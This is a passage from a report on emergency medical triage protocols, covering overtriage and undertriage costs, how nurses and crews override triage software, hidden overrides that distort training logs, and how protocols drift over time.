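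The result also depended on other assumptions. When the team fixed every input at its average instead of allowing for uncertainty, the least sensitive tool was best at both prices. If moderately injured patients gained even a quarter as much from trauma centres as severely injured ones, the best tool at £30,000 was one that sent almost everybody to a trauma centre. The model also relied on Dutch patient records and North American estimates of how much trauma centres help.

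The evidence on whether undertriage harms patients is mixed. *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents* cites an American study of patients who met the criteria for a full trauma team. Of those who did not get one, 30% died, compared with 21% of those who did. But *Evaluation of Prehospital Undertriage in Relation to Trauma Team Activation* found no worse outcomes among undertriaged patients at 12 large German centres. The undertriaged group was small, and all the hospitals had specialist staff on hand, so these patients were still close to expert care.

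In their 2026 study, Fuller and colleagues calculated which triage tool was best for each number of false alarms that a service might accept per major trauma patient found. Between 6 and 16 false alarms, which correspond to thresholds of about 14% and 6%, the best tool had a sensitivity of 37% and a specificity of 95%. For a service that would accept 19, a more sensitive tool was better.

### The case for erring high

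Jeff Clawson, who wrote the first dispatch protocols in Salt Lake City, still defends them against the charge of overtriage. In *Does The MPDS Over-Triage?*, Scott and Clawson (2026) argue that a dispatch code records a risk at the time of the call, not a prediction of what the crew will find. A patient may be confused when the caller rings and alert when the ambulance arrives. The crew may then blame the dispatcher, who was right to treat the confusion as dangerous.

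This is a fair point about any single call, but to tell whether a code is set too high, an ambulance service has to look at everyone who received the code and check whether the share with a real emergency is above its threshold.

Scott and Clawson also point out that local services, not their protocol, decide how an ambulance travels. Services can use the protocol's roughly 900 codes to match the response to the risk. For a person of 35 or over with chest pain but no other warning signs, the standard recommendation is one advanced ambulance without lights and sirens. Clammy skin or a history of heart attack raises the code, and the recommendation then includes lights and sirens. A service that uses lights and sirens for every call is therefore responsible for much of its own overtriage.

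The paper ends by comparing triage to golf, in which a putt may roll past the hole but a short one "can never go in". The comparison leaves out that overtriaging one patient can use up care that another needs.

Hospitals defend overtriage on more practical grounds. *Evaluation of a trauma team activation protocol revision* describes a Norwegian hospital with overtriage of 74%, where false alarms gave practice to a team that rarely saw severe injuries. Unneeded staff could leave after the first examination, and the extra staff helped clear the emergency department. The hospital still missed 28% of its seriously injured patients, so a high rate of false alarms does not guarantee few misses.

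Some apparent false alarms are also real emergencies that the reference standard doesn't count. In *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, 21% of the patients counted as overtriaged needed an emergency intervention. The figure was 44% among those flagged for a stab or gunshot wound above the elbow or knee.

### Which costs researchers have measured

Money is the easiest cost to measure, but estimates differ widely. *Costs of Transfer From Nontrauma to Trauma Centers* found that Ontario patients with minor injuries cost 6.5% more over 30 days when a local hospital transferred them to a trauma centre than when it admitted them. The extra cost came to about C$1.09 million a year, which is small for a province of over 14 million people. The researchers assumed that every patient would otherwise have had a local hospital bed, which lowered the estimate. The American Association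 for the Surgery of Trauma cites a study that put the cost of overtriage above $130 million.

The harm to other patients could be much more serious, but the evidence for it is weaker. Around Tampere, crews made about 53 needless trips with lights and sirens each day, in an area with 38 advanced ambulances. Some of those trips must have left a crew further from the next real emergency. Salminen and colleagues didn't measure how often that happened or whether anyone was harmed. They cite other research for the risks of crashes and exhausted crews.

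Emergency departments have the same problem when overtriaged patients join the queue ahead of urgent ones. The added wait depends on how many doctors are free, and the accuracy studies rarely record it.

Loss of trust is even harder to measure. Scott and Clawson describe paramedics who dismiss a dispatch code as an overtriage error when the patient seems well. If crews come to expect overtriage, they may respond less carefully to the next call with the same code. People who review an AI gate's alarms could develop the same habit, particularly if only one alarm in 50 is real.

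The threshold formula treats the harm from a false alarm as fixed, but that harm grows as staff become busier. *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents* notes that overtriage is a particular strain outside normal working hours, when fewer staff are available. A needless ambulance trip does far more harm when it takes the last available crew than when ten crews are idle. Similarly, when an AI gate passes cases to human reviewers who already have a backlog, each extra false alarm delays any real emergency behind it, so a threshold that worked on a quiet day may be too low on a busy one.

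## When staff override the protocol

Triage staff can usually override the urgency level a protocol assigns and set their own. In Dutch calls about possible strokes and chest discomfort, overrides roughly halved the share of dangerously ill callers whose urgency was rated too low. They made no clear difference to that share in calls about shortness of breath. A small London study found no sign that dispatchers who raised a call's priority were picking out sicker patients. Many overrides are also missing from the logs.

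### Overrides checked against outcomes

To judge an override, researchers need to know the level the protocol computed, the level the patient finally got, and what was wrong with the patient. Three Dutch studies of telephone triage had all this information. Erkelens and colleagues studied callers with a possible stroke, Spek and colleagues callers who were short of breath, and a companion study covered chest discomfort. Two other studies only compared the outcomes of overridden cases with those of cases that staff had left alone. One used a year of London ambulance calls. The other, *Performance of the Dutch Triage standard in managing fever in children* (Gottwald, de Bont and colleagues, 2026), used consultations at 18 Dutch out-of-hours centres.

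| Patients | Overridden | Direction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Possible stroke (1,269)** | 42.6% | 67% upward | Sensitivity 0.72 to 0.86, specificity 0.48 to 0.40 |
| **Chest discomfort (2,023)** | 13.2% | 83% upward | Sensitivity 0.73 to 0.86, specificity 0.43 to 0.34 |
| **Shortness of breath (1,833)** | 30.2% | 59% downward | Sensitivity 0.56 to 0.54, specificity 0.61 to 0.65 |
| **Children with fever (22,089)** | 7.8% | Unknown | No clear effect on the link between urgency and hospital referral |
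| **London ambulance calls** | Few | Upward only | No clear difference in cardiac arrests or emergency transport |

The rates for the three telephone studies are probably closer than they look. The stroke and breathlessness studies counted any change of level. The chest discomfort study seems to have counted only changes between high urgency (help within an hour) and low urgency. Its upgrades exceeded its downgrades by 8.8 percentage points (11.0% versus 2.2%), which is exactly how much the share of callers rated high urgency rose (from 59.7% to 68.5%).

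In the stroke calls, overrides gave adequate ratings to about 100 more of the 696 seriously ill callers and needlessly high ratings to about 45 more of the other 573, so they found about two more emergencies for each extra false alarm. In the chest discomfort calls, overrides found 35 more emergencies but caused about 140 more false alarms, or about four for each extra emergency found.

The nurses raised the ratings of sick callers more often than those of well callers. In the stroke calls, the number of missed patients fell by half, while the number of well callers with a low rating fell by only a sixth. For chest discomfort, the falls were nearly a half and a fifth. If the nurses had picked at random from the callers the software rated low, they would have raised the same proportion of sick and well callers.

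The stroke result is probably slightly too favourable. Erkelens and colleagues accepted a U3 rating (help within three hours) as adequate for a transient ischaemic attack, but they also counted U3 as low urgency for callers with nothing serious. Raising a caller from U4 to U3 therefore counted as a success if the caller had had an attack, and did not count as an error if the caller had not. Some callers whom nurses told to wait may also have had brief attacks that doctors never diagnosed.

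Erkelens and colleagues concluded that overruling made triage safer without making it less efficient, because specificity before and after overruling had overlapping confidence intervals. Checking for overlap is a weak test when both sets of ratings cover the same callers. The extra false alarms are a real drawback, even if a small one compared with the emergencies found.

The software had the most room for improvement on shortness of breath, where it caught only 56% of life-threatening cases. After overrides, five fewer of the 305 dangerously ill callers had a high rating, a difference that could easily be chance. There were 63 fewer false alarms. If the five extra misses were real, the overrides were worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm.

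Overrides did reduce the number of worst errors in these calls. The software gave 22 of the dangerously ill callers its lowest rating, U5 (telephone advice only). After the nurses and doctors made their changes, that number fell to 13. Sensitivity does not reflect this improvement because both U3 and U5 count as low ratings.

### When an upgrade adds nothing

The London study tested whether dispatchers using the Medical Priority Dispatch System could sense danger that its script had missed. The researchers compared calls that dispatchers had raised from Charlie to Delta, one level up, with calls left at Charlie. They made a similar comparison for calls raised to Echo, the highest level. If the dispatchers' instincts were good, the patients in the upgraded calls should have been sicker.

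Calls raised to Delta did not appear to be more serious than those left at Charlie. None turned out to be a cardiac arrest, and the odds that the crew would take the patient to hospital as an emergency were 0.89 times those for calls left at Charlie. However, the confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 2.33, so the true odds could have been about a third of those for Charlie calls or more than twice as high. For cardiac arrest, the interval ran from zero to 41.

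The researchers, who had ties to the protocol's owner, concluded that automated call-taking is more accurate than dispatchers' judgment, but the study included too few upgraded calls to show that. It does give a reason not to assume that every upgrade reflects insight, and its method would work well on a larger set of calls.

Gottwald and colleagues found that higher urgency ratings were associated with more hospital referrals, and that this association was about as strong when a nurse had overruled the software as when she had not. If the recorded rating was the nurse's, her judgment predicted referral about as well as the software's did. If it was the software's, her override made no visible difference to referrals. The records did not show whether nurses had raised or lowered the urgency, or why.

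### Which ratings nurses change

Nurses at two Dutch hospitals overruled the Manchester system for 1,714 children, or 10% of those they triaged. *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care* reports that the system rated 735 of these children "very urgent" and that nurses lowered the rating for 720, or 98%. From that figure alone, nurses seem to have mostly found the system too cautious.

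But at the lower levels, nurses lowered only 73 of the 384 "urgent" ratings they overruled and 22 of the 509 "standard" ones, so they must have raised the rest. Across the three levels, they lowered 815 ratings and raised 813, which pulled children towards the middle of the scale.

Nobody knows how many of these changes were right, because the researchers left the overruled children out of their accuracy figures. They think including these children would have made the system look less accurate. Lowering a "very urgent" rating was probably right, since only about one in eight of the other children with that rating belonged in the top two categories.

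Fever was the deciding sign for 27% of the overruled ratings, compared with 15% of the ratings in the main analysis. The researchers found that fever was a poor guide to urgency, especially in older children, and suggested that feverish children over three months old might be given a lower level. The hospitals could have learned from the nurses' overrides that the fever rule needed changing, even before anyone had built a reference standard.

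### An audit of Australian nurses

Healthdirect, Australia's national telephone advice line, records three decisions in each call: the level the software computes, the level the nurse chooses, and what the nurse and caller finally agree to do. *Audit of the healthdirect nurse triage service* (McKenzie and Shagar, 2023) examined 44,412 calls about abdominal pain in adults, limb pain in adults and vomiting in toddlers. The software recommended going to an emergency department immediately in 59% of them. Nurses raised another 694 calls, or 1.6% of the total, to that level.

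The audit reports 118 downgrades, or 0.3%. That figure is the net increase in callers given advice less urgent than going to an emergency department, after 694 upgrades moved callers out of that group. For the published totals to add up, nurses must have downgraded at least 812 calls, so downgrades were slightly more common than upgrades, though both were rare.

Nurses had upgraded more calls in 2021, when the software was less cautious. In a similar set of calls from that year, the software sent 29% of callers to an emergency department, and nurses upgraded 5.7% of all calls. The rate later fell partly because the software left fewer callers to upgrade. But it also fell among callers the software had not sent to an emergency department, from 8.0% to 3.8%. A low override rate therefore does not prove that staff trust the software's judgment. The software may have become so cautious that staff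 seldom see a reason to upgrade a call.

Four clinicians then listened to a sample of calls, including 75 that nurses had upgraded to an emergency department. They judged that the software had rated 26 of these callers too low and nine too high. After the nurses' upgrades, none was rated too low and 32 were rated too high. The nurses corrected 26 cases of undertriage and created 23 cases of overtriage, which is a net benefit if undertriage is even slightly worse than overtriage.

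McKenzie and Shagar emphasise that the nurses corrected every undertriaged call in this group. Their sampling method made that almost inevitable, because every call in the sample had ended in advice to go to an emergency department at once. Only a caller who needed an ambulance could still have been undertriaged. The audit had no matching sample of downgrades, which are the overrides most likely to put a patient in danger.

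The clinicians' standard was also loose. In an early test on 16 calls, they scored only 0.23 to 0.37 for agreement, where 1 is perfect. In at least 17 of the 75 upgraded calls, they accepted both the software's advice to see a doctor within hours and the nurse's advice to go to hospital immediately.

In another 75 sampled calls, the nurse did not send the caller to an emergency department, but the caller went anyway. The clinicians thought 11 of these callers were still rated too low after the nurse's assessment. Once the callers had played their part in the decision, only one of the 11 was still rated too low, but the number rated too high had risen from 15 to 33. The sample included only callers who ended up going to hospital, so it can't show how often nurses missed an emergency and the caller accepted the advice.

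Many upgrades had little to do with how ill the patient was. The clinicians cited the nurse's clinical judgment as a factor in 44% of upgrades, the lack of a less urgent service in 37%, and the nurse's failure to help the caller find one in 20%. If a caller needs a doctor within six hours and no surgery is open, hospital may be the only practical choice, even though the symptoms are no more urgent.

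In another recorded call, a nurse probably should have overruled the software but did not. A caller with advanced cancer was in growing pain while the nurse asked every question on the list for abdominal pain, including one about scuba diving. Both the software and the nurse recommended seeing a doctor within hours, and the plan changed to an emergency department only at the end of the call.

Workload may make such lapses more likely. One NHS Direct nurse told O'Cathain and colleagues that the Christmas rush brought so many similar calls that the nurse ended up "just going through the motions".

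### Overrides that leave no trace

Nurses can change the software's result without pressing the override button. For *Tinkering and overruling the computer decision support system* (2020), researchers played recordings of calls about suspected heart problems to 24 Dutch triage nurses and asked them to explain their decisions. When the software's triage level clashed with their own view, the nurses adjusted what they had entered until the software agreed, openly overruled it, accepted its level, or passed the decision to a GP.

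Only an open override is certain to be counted as an override. If a nurse adjusts the answers or accepts a level she thinks is wrong, the record shows that she agreed with the software. Adjusting the answers also makes the caller's recorded symptoms slightly different from the real ones.

The English nurses who learned to steer their software did so partly to protect themselves. O'Cathain and colleagues explain that advice was easier to defend if it matched the software and something went wrong. One nurse knew that the chest pain questions would "give a high end point straight away". Another spoke of "somehow making the guideline work for you".

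Some NHS Direct sites did not allow nurses to lower the level the software assigned. A nurse who is convinced that a rating is too high can still get around such a ban by choosing a different set of questions or entering a milder answer. So although the ban should prevent some dangerous downgrades, it may also turn some open downgrades into hidden ones that managers can't review.

Other overrides are lost because nobody updates the record. In about 20% of the Dutch stroke calls, Erkelens and colleagues could hear that the nurse had overruled the software but could not tell from the record what the new level was. In their example, the system showed U3, but the nurse told the caller that an ambulance was on its way. The software prompts nurses for a reason when they overrule it, but they can finish the call without giving one.

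About 250 calls, or one in five, had no reliable final level in the record. These made up nearly half of the study's 541 overrides. Three experienced GPs, who did not know the diagnoses, reviewed these calls and decided what the final level had been. This was sensible, but the improvement in sensitivity from 0.72 to 0.86 therefore partly reflects how they interpreted the calls. The chest discomfort study had the same problem in about 15% of its calls.

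The missing entries may also partly explain why Gottwald and colleagues found so few overrides. Their 7.8% came from electronic records, whereas the teams that found rates of 30% and 43% listened to calls. Nurses may also have less reason to disagree with the software about fever in children, so the size of the undercount is unknown.

### What a model would learn from these logs

A developer who trains a model on triage logs might treat the recorded answers as what the patient said and the recorded level as the right response. The table lists some ways that could go wrong.

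| What the nurse did | What the log shows | What the model would learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Entered "severe" pain for a caller who said "moderate", because the caller's breathing sounded bad** | Severe pain, high urgency, no override | Severe pain is urgent, which the rule already covers |
| **Sent an ambulance but left the level at U3** | U3 | Callers like this can wait three hours |
| **Sent a caller to hospital because no surgery was open** | An upgrade | These symptoms are more urgent than the rule allows |
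| **Accepted a level she thought was too high** | Agreement | The rule was right |

In the first case, the nurse's adjustment protects the caller, but the model learns nothing about breathing. This becomes a problem when patients begin typing their own answers. A patient in the same condition enters "moderate", nobody adjusts it, and the model gives a lower level than the nurse would have. Tests on the old logs would not reveal this, because the test data also contains the adjusted answers.

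Audits that measure agreement have a similar weakness. The Medical Republic's *AI triage works, sending people to the right care, Healthdirect finds* quotes the line's chief executive as saying nurses agreed with its newer AI triage in 83% of cases. That figure alone cannot show who was right in the other 17%, or how often nurses went along with advice they doubted.

Developers can avoid some of these errors by storing the patient's own words, the answers staff entered, the level the rule computed, the action staff took and their reason for any change. The reason matters because a model should learn from an upgrade made for laboured breathing but not from one made because the surgery was closed. Staff will also leave gaps in these records, as the Dutch nurses did, so someone has to compare a sample of the logs with recordings or full transcripts.

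### Writing judgment into the protocol

American ambulance crews can act on a suspicion without breaking their trauma guideline, because the guideline includes their judgment among its criteria. Newgard and colleagues explain that the 2021 version divides these criteria by risk. High-risk criteria include a suspected pelvic fracture and a blood oxygen level below 90%. Moderate-risk criteria include a group called "EMS Judgment" (EMS stands for emergency medical services).

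Earlier versions called this group "Special Considerations". It alerts crews to patients the other criteria may miss, such as people aged 65 or over who have had a low-level fall, or patients who depend on a ventilator. Crews are to consider what the region's hospitals can offer, and they can ask a doctor for advice by radio or telephone.

Crews already relied heavily on judgment. A study of 213,869 injured patients in the western United States between 2006 and 2008 found that 41,191 met at least one criterion for a trauma centre. Crews cited their own judgment for 40% of these patients, more than any other criterion. They cited judgment alone for 21%, or about 8,800 people.

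Crew judgment was a weak sign of serious injury. After the researchers adjusted for the other criteria, patients whom crews flagged by judgment had 1.23 times the odds of a serious injury (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.47). Its value also varied between sites. For comparison, the 2021 panel generally wanted a likelihood ratio of at least two, although it assessed each sign alone. The researchers still thought judgment was useful because it identified some high-risk patients whom every other criterion missed.

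Even a weak criterion of this kind has two advantages over an ordinary override. Crews record it, so researchers can count the cases and check how they turned out. On paper, it also lets crews use their judgment only to take a patient to a trauma centre, not to ignore a high-risk injury.

Crews also use judgment to send fewer patients to trauma centres. *The role of emergency medical service providers in the decision-making process* reports that crews in the centre of the Netherlands took 72% of adults who met the criteria for a top-level trauma centre to one, while crews in the province of Brabant took only 42%. Distance to the nearest top-level centre influenced the Brabant crews' decisions. A long drive can be a good reason to choose a nearer hospital, but an auditor who sees only the criteria and the destination will count that choice as a failure to follow the protocol.

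Crews in England also depart from their checklists, and Fuller and colleagues measured what happened when they did. They applied each ambulance service's written criteria to 2,757 patient records and examined which patients crews had actually taken to a trauma centre with a call ahead. The checklist figures for London and the West Midlands cover only the mandatory criteria.

| Service | Checklist sensitivity | Crews' sensitivity | Checklist specificity | Crews' specificity |
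|---|---|---|---|---|
| **London** | 56% | 67% | 85% | 89% |
| **West Midlands** | 46% | 48% | 88% | 98% |
| **South Western** | 33% | 26% | 92% | 98% |

In London and the West Midlands, crews appear to have missed less major trauma and raised fewer false alarms than their mandatory criteria would have. South Western crews also raised fewer false alarms than their checklist would have, but missed more major trauma. The comparison is rough because the researchers tested each checklist on patients from all four services in the study, while the crews' figures come only from their own service. If London's patients were younger, for example, its crews may have had an easier task.

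The crews identified 81% of seriously injured children under 16 but only 23% of seriously injured people over 90. Serious injuries are often less obvious in very old people, and crews may also have doubted that a long journey to a trauma centre would help them. The records do not distinguish missed injuries from deliberate choices. Among patients whom crews did not take to a trauma centre with a call ahead, fewer than 1% needed an urgent trauma intervention.

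### What makes an override helpful

An override is more likely to help if staff have information that the protocol does not use. The Dutch nurses who discussed their heart calls said they listened to callers' tone of voice and breathing and formed a mental picture of the patient. Erkelens and colleagues think nurses and their supervising GPs pick up vital information that the software's questions leave out.

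Overrides may have helped less with shortness of breath partly because the software already asks about breathing. A nurse who hears a caller gasping may only be confirming an answer that has already raised the computed rating. Among callers whose recordings gave this information, 24% of those with a high computed rating could not speak in full sentences, compared with 8% of those with a low one.

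Nurses are also more willing to raise the urgency level for some complaints than for others. Spek and colleagues suggest that chest pain calls are more stressful because missed heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths cause most of the serious incidents at Dutch out-of-hours centres. They also suggest that nurses know how often stroke symptoms turn out to be serious. If they are right, some upgrades come from fear of a particular mistake rather than from anything unusual about the caller. Such upgrades can still prevent harm, but nurses will make fewer of them for dangerous conditions that they fear less.

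Covid-19 is another possible reason, since Spek and colleagues collected their calls between September 2020 and August 2021. Severe infection accounted for 110 of the 305 life-threatening cases, and nurses had little experience of it. But the same researchers found similar accuracy for breathless callers before the pandemic, so Covid-19 is unlikely to explain the whole result.

Whether it is safer for staff to raise or lower an urgency rating depends on which mistake the protocol tends to make. Among callers the Dutch software rated as low urgency, 9% of those with chest discomfort and 13% of those who were short of breath had a dangerous condition. If missing a dangerous condition is as bad as 19 false alarms, upgrading a caller is worthwhile when the chance of such a condition is above 5%. Both groups are above that threshold, so even upgrading callers from them at random would be worthwhile.

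That ratio is too harsh for most of these calls, because a low rating usually meant a wait of up to three hours rather than no care. Of the 41 seriously ill chest discomfort callers who still had a low rating after overrides, 88% were rated U3. Still, when a protocol misses a quarter or more of emergencies, a nurse can easily make a useful upgrade, but a downgrade is risky. "Very urgent" ratings for Dutch children were the opposite case, because most were too high to begin with.

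There is little evidence that consulting a doctor makes overrides more reliable. Nurses consulted a GP in 59% of the stroke calls, and a GP took part in 47% of the breathlessness calls. Overrides in the breathlessness study often followed a conversation with a GP, but sensitivity did not improve. None of the Dutch studies compared overrides that nurses made alone with those they made after speaking to a GP. The routine reassessment of NHS 111 calls showed that clinical training does not guarantee fewer misses either.

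## How protocols and their use drift over time

A triage protocol can keep its name for decades while its error rates change. Its owners may revise the rules, staff may apply the same rules differently, a country or hospital may edit its own version, or the mix of patients calling may change. In Quebec, one revision raised four times as many ambulance codes as it lowered. In the Netherlands, the share of calls rated highly urgent grew by more than half in three years, and no revision clearly explains it. Changes to the Manchester system's rules for feverish children, which researchers had tested against patient outcomes, worked better.

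### Revisions that mostly move upward

Ambulance dispatchers in Quebec use the questions and codes of the Medical Priority Dispatch System, but a provincial committee of experts decides how urgent each code is. Crews always use lights and sirens for the two most urgent levels, P0 and P1. They can choose whether to use them at P3, and are not allowed to at P4 and P7. P2, P5 and P6 are for transfers between hospitals.

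In June 2023 the committee changed the level of 126 codes, raising 102 and lowering 24. For *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* (2025), Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues examined 96,099 dispatches around Quebec City from the same five months of 2021, 2022 and 2023. They counted P0, P1 and P3 as urgent. Their reference standard was whether the paramedics, after examining the patient, decided the trip to hospital was time-sensitive.

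| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity** | 93.3% | 94.4% | 95.5% |
| **Specificity** | 27.4% | 25.6% | 22.6% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 24.5% | 24.9% | 22.3% |

Only the 2023 figures come from after the revision. Sensitivity had already risen and specificity had already fallen between 2021 and 2022, so the revision cannot account for the whole change. About a fifth of the patients were urgent, which means that from 2022 to 2023 the system recognised about two more emergencies per 1,000 dispatches and raised about 24 more false alarms. That is a good trade only if a miss is at least 11 times as bad as a false alarm. (The paper also gives rates of overtriage and undertriage, but these do not follow the formulas in its methods section.)

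The revision affected 6,263 calls, or 16% of the volume in 2023, but only about 622 of them moved from a non-urgent level to an urgent one. Most of the others probably moved between levels that the researchers grouped together. Raising a code from P3 to P1 makes lights and sirens compulsory without changing sensitivity or specificity, so the table may understate how much more urgently ambulances travelled. Nurses in Quebec phone P4 and P7 callers to look for an alternative to an ambulance, and the 622 or so callers moved to an urgent level no longer qualified for this service.

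Nicoletta and colleagues also assessed the same calls using the protocol's standard priorities. Sensitivity over the three years would have been 90.0% instead of 94.5%, and specificity 32.6% instead of 25.0%. The committee's priorities were more cautious than the standard ones, but both sets were equally good at telling urgent patients from the rest, scoring 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

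The paper doesn't give the committee's reasons for raising so many codes. One likely cause is that a committee is more likely to hear about a code that was too low than one that was too high. If an ambulance arrives late and the patient dies, the family may complain, and an investigator can point to the low code. Raising it is an obvious remedy. If a crew rushes to someone with a minor back strain, it takes the patient to hospital and nobody investigates. Any harm falls on another caller, who waited longer for an ambulance, and that caller's record will probably not mention the back strain.

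Over the three periods, the Quebec system gave a non-urgent level to 1,082 patients whom paramedics considered urgent, and an urgent level to 57,484 whom they considered stable. A committee could read the files of the missed cases one by one, but there are too many false alarms to review that way. Each decision to raise a code's priority may be reasonable on its own, because a miss is usually much worse than a false alarm, but false alarms keep accumulating unless somebody also looks for codes to lower. Falls would be one place to start, because the system rated 10,583 of them as urgent and paramedics found 90% of those patients stable.

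The protocol's owners objected to how the study counted overtriage. Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025), in *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error*, argue that the levels the study calls urgent require very different responses. They also make the familiar argument that a code reflects the risk at the time of the call. They compare the dispatcher to a hospital triage nurse, who doesn't pick out the few patients bound for intensive care and send everyone else home.

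One recommendation is that Quebec use more than five types of response. For example, an 82-year-old woman who has fallen and may have broken her hip can get one of three codes depending on how long she has been on the floor, because the risk of muscle damage grows with time. Each code could have its own response.

The grouping affects specificity, which rose from 25.0% to 42.4% when Nicoletta and colleagues left out P3 calls. But paramedics also found 51% of P0 patients and 67.5% of P1 patients stable, so P3 calls are not the only source of false alarms. The grouping also cannot explain the change between 2022 and 2023, because the researchers counted the same way each year.

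Revisions can also lower the urgency a protocol assigns. Until September 2019, the Netherlands Triage Standard (NTS) gave U3, or help within a few hours, to anyone who could not put normal weight on an injured limb. A revision then lowered this to U4. Rijpkema and colleagues found that U3 ratings for injuries fell considerably afterward and U4 ratings rose. One nurse explained that a caller with a sprained ankle could now be advised to cool and raise the leg, and to ring back if that didn't help. Skipr reports a similar shift after a later change to the rule on persistent vomiting. The old rule had advised U2 even when the cause was not urgent.

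Other Dutch revisions had little or no visible effect. In 2018 the NTS gained a new U2 answer for injuries, but the pattern of ratings stayed the same. The use of new rules can also take time to stabilize. When the NTS added a complaint for blocked or broken drains, tubes and catheters, nurses changed the computed level in 18% of calls in the first month, but in fewer than 10% in every month of 2019. Some nurses recorded U5 for these calls, although the new rules did not offer that level.

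### Rising urgency under the same name

Dutch general practitioners complained for years that the NTS classified too many calls as urgent. Smits, Jansen and Verheij (2018), in *Zorggebruik en urgentie op de HAP tussen 2013 en 2016*, checked the complaint against the records of 21 or 22 out-of-hours organisations serving about 9.9 million people. The share of contacts with one of the three highest urgency levels (U0 to U2) rose from 12.6% in 2013 to 19.6% in 2016. The trade association for these organisations had reported a share of 6.3% in 2009, two years before the NTS was introduced.

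The share tripled in seven years, but the introduction of the NTS cannot explain all of the increase. The 2009 figure comes from a different dataset, and the NTS had already been in use for two years when the rise after 2013 began. The organisations in the study also changed slightly from year to year, although Smits and colleagues saw the same pattern in the 15 that took part throughout.

Jansen, de Hoon and colleagues (2017), in *Ontwikkelingen op de huisartsenpost*, had already tested several other explanations, using 19 organisations with complete records for 2013 to 2015. The number of contacts stayed at about 245 per 1,000 inhabitants while those rated U1 or U2 rose from 34 to 43, so demand was not the cause. U1 and U2 contacts rose about 36% among people under 45 and only about 15% among those aged 65 and over, although many people had expected an ageing population and cuts to long-term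 care to bring in sicker old people. U1 and U2 contacts also rose for every group of health problems.

Researchers disagree about whether revisions to the NTS contributed. Kruyswijk (2018), in *Triage op de post*, cites an analysis by Nivel, the Dutch institute for health services research, and concludes that the rise was too general to have been caused by rule changes. Rijpkema and colleagues, who work at Nivel, write that the institute suspected in the same analysis that revisions had affected certain complaints. The largest increases were for abdominal pain in adults, chest pain, neurological deficit and shortness of breath, so revisions could have added to a broader trend.

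The differences between organisations are better evidence. From 2013 to 2015, the change in U2 contacts ranged from a fall of 3% to a rise of 88%, although the organisations all used a standard with the same name. At one, U2 grew from 8.8% to 16% of contacts while U3 shrank from 53.1% to 39%. A national change in rules or patients would probably have had a more even effect, so local practice must have mattered.

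Kruyswijk describes how local practice differed. Some nurses had to ask every question about immediate danger before ticking the box that marks the patient as safe, while others could judge from the conversation. Some had to follow the scripts exactly, and others could use them as an aid.

Jansen and colleagues suggest that centres had become more anxious to prevent serious incidents, and note that nurses often followed the protocol strictly. If nurses had once lowered cautious ratings and then stopped doing so, better compliance would have raised urgency without any change to the rules. Nobody has tested this, because the studies from these years did not separate the level the protocol computed from the nurse's final one.

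The studies also did not compare the ratings with diagnoses, so the additional high ratings may have been correct. Jansen and colleagues say people may have begun to use the centres more for problems that could not wait.

The rise did not continue. Among the organisations that Rijpkema and colleagues studied, U2 made up 19% of contacts in 2017, 2018 and 2019. Nivel reported 15% for 2024, with another 3% at U1. These reports cover different organisations, so small changes between them mean little.

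Recorded urgency levels can also change when patients' actual urgency has not. Nurses told Rijpkema and colleagues that when centres refer a patient with a plaster cast problem to a hospital, some keep the U3 rating because the patient needs help within hours, while others change it to U5 because the centre has nothing more to do. If a centre switched from keeping U3 to recording U5, its patients would seem less ill. Ratings also vary by day, so someone with a wound who calls on Sunday evening is more likely to get U5 and see their own doctor on Monday, while the same person calling on Friday evening is more likely to get U3.

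### Local editions of one protocol

Hospitals that say they use the Manchester system may be using different rules. In the three-hospital study by Zachariasse and colleagues, both Rotterdam hospitals used the Dutch translation of the second edition, but Erasmus MC had added its own changes for children with fever. The Lisbon hospital used the Portuguese translation, which already included the third edition's fever changes, which differed from Erasmus MC's, and a few extra discriminators.

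Zachariasse and colleagues recalculated the results as if neither hospital had made the fever changes. The comparison suggested that in Lisbon the changes had raised specificity for children and left sensitivity about the same. At Erasmus MC, they had raised specificity but slightly lowered sensitivity, which meant fewer false alarms but slightly less safety. The researchers judged that the changes had improved triage at both hospitals.

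These changes came about differently from a typical increase in urgency after a missed emergency. Erasmus MC based its new fever rule on earlier research, and researchers then checked the rule against vital signs, treatment and admissions, which could have shown that the change was a mistake. A committee that reads only reports of missed emergencies has no similar way to learn that it has raised an urgency code too far.

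The German edition differs more. Gräff, Goldschmidt and colleagues (2014), in *The German Version of the Manchester Triage System and Its Quality Criteria*, explain that its editors merged some flowcharts, added others and changed discriminators in ways that affect the urgency level. They also shortened the maximum waits to 90 minutes for the second-lowest level and 120 minutes for the lowest, which has a four-hour limit in Manchester.

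Gräff and colleagues argued that studies of the English-language version could not show whether the German version worked, so they examined 45,469 visits to the University Hospital Bonn in 2010 and 2011. Of the patients who went to intensive or intermediate care, nurses had put 82% in the top two levels. Zachariasse and colleagues found a similar 80% to 86% for adults who died in the emergency department or went to intensive care, but their figures leave out intermediate care.

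The German edition therefore seems to work about as well as the others, but the study can't show whether the editors' changes helped. That would have required applying both sets of rules to the same patients, as Zachariasse and colleagues did for fever.

### When the patients change

Within weeks, the Covid-19 pandemic changed who called for help. *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on the accuracy of telephone triage* compares calls to three Dutch out-of-hours centres in spring 2019 and spring 2020. Calls about shortness of breath or chest discomfort rose from 3,506 to 4,955. The researchers could get diagnoses for only 3,064 of these callers, because many of the patients' own doctors did not take part.

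| | Spring 2019 | Spring 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| **Callers with a known diagnosis** | 1,224 | 1,840 |
| **Had a life-threatening condition** | 162 (13.2%) | 154 (8.4%) |
| **Sensitivity** | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| **Specificity** | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| **Positive predictive value** | 0.16 | 0.11 |

*Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on the accuracy of telephone triage* shows that positive predictive value fell by almost a third during the pandemic, while sensitivity held steady and specificity improved. Predictive value fell because many more people with minor illnesses called, while the number of emergencies hardly changed. A manager who tracked only the share of urgent ratings that were correct would have concluded that triage was getting worse.

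With only about 160 emergencies in each period, sensitivity could have changed by several percentage points without the study detecting it. The mix of emergencies also changed. Acute heart failure fell from 35 cases to 18, and severe Covid-19 accounted for 37 of the cases in 2020. The steady overall sensitivity could hide better triage for one illness and worse triage for another.

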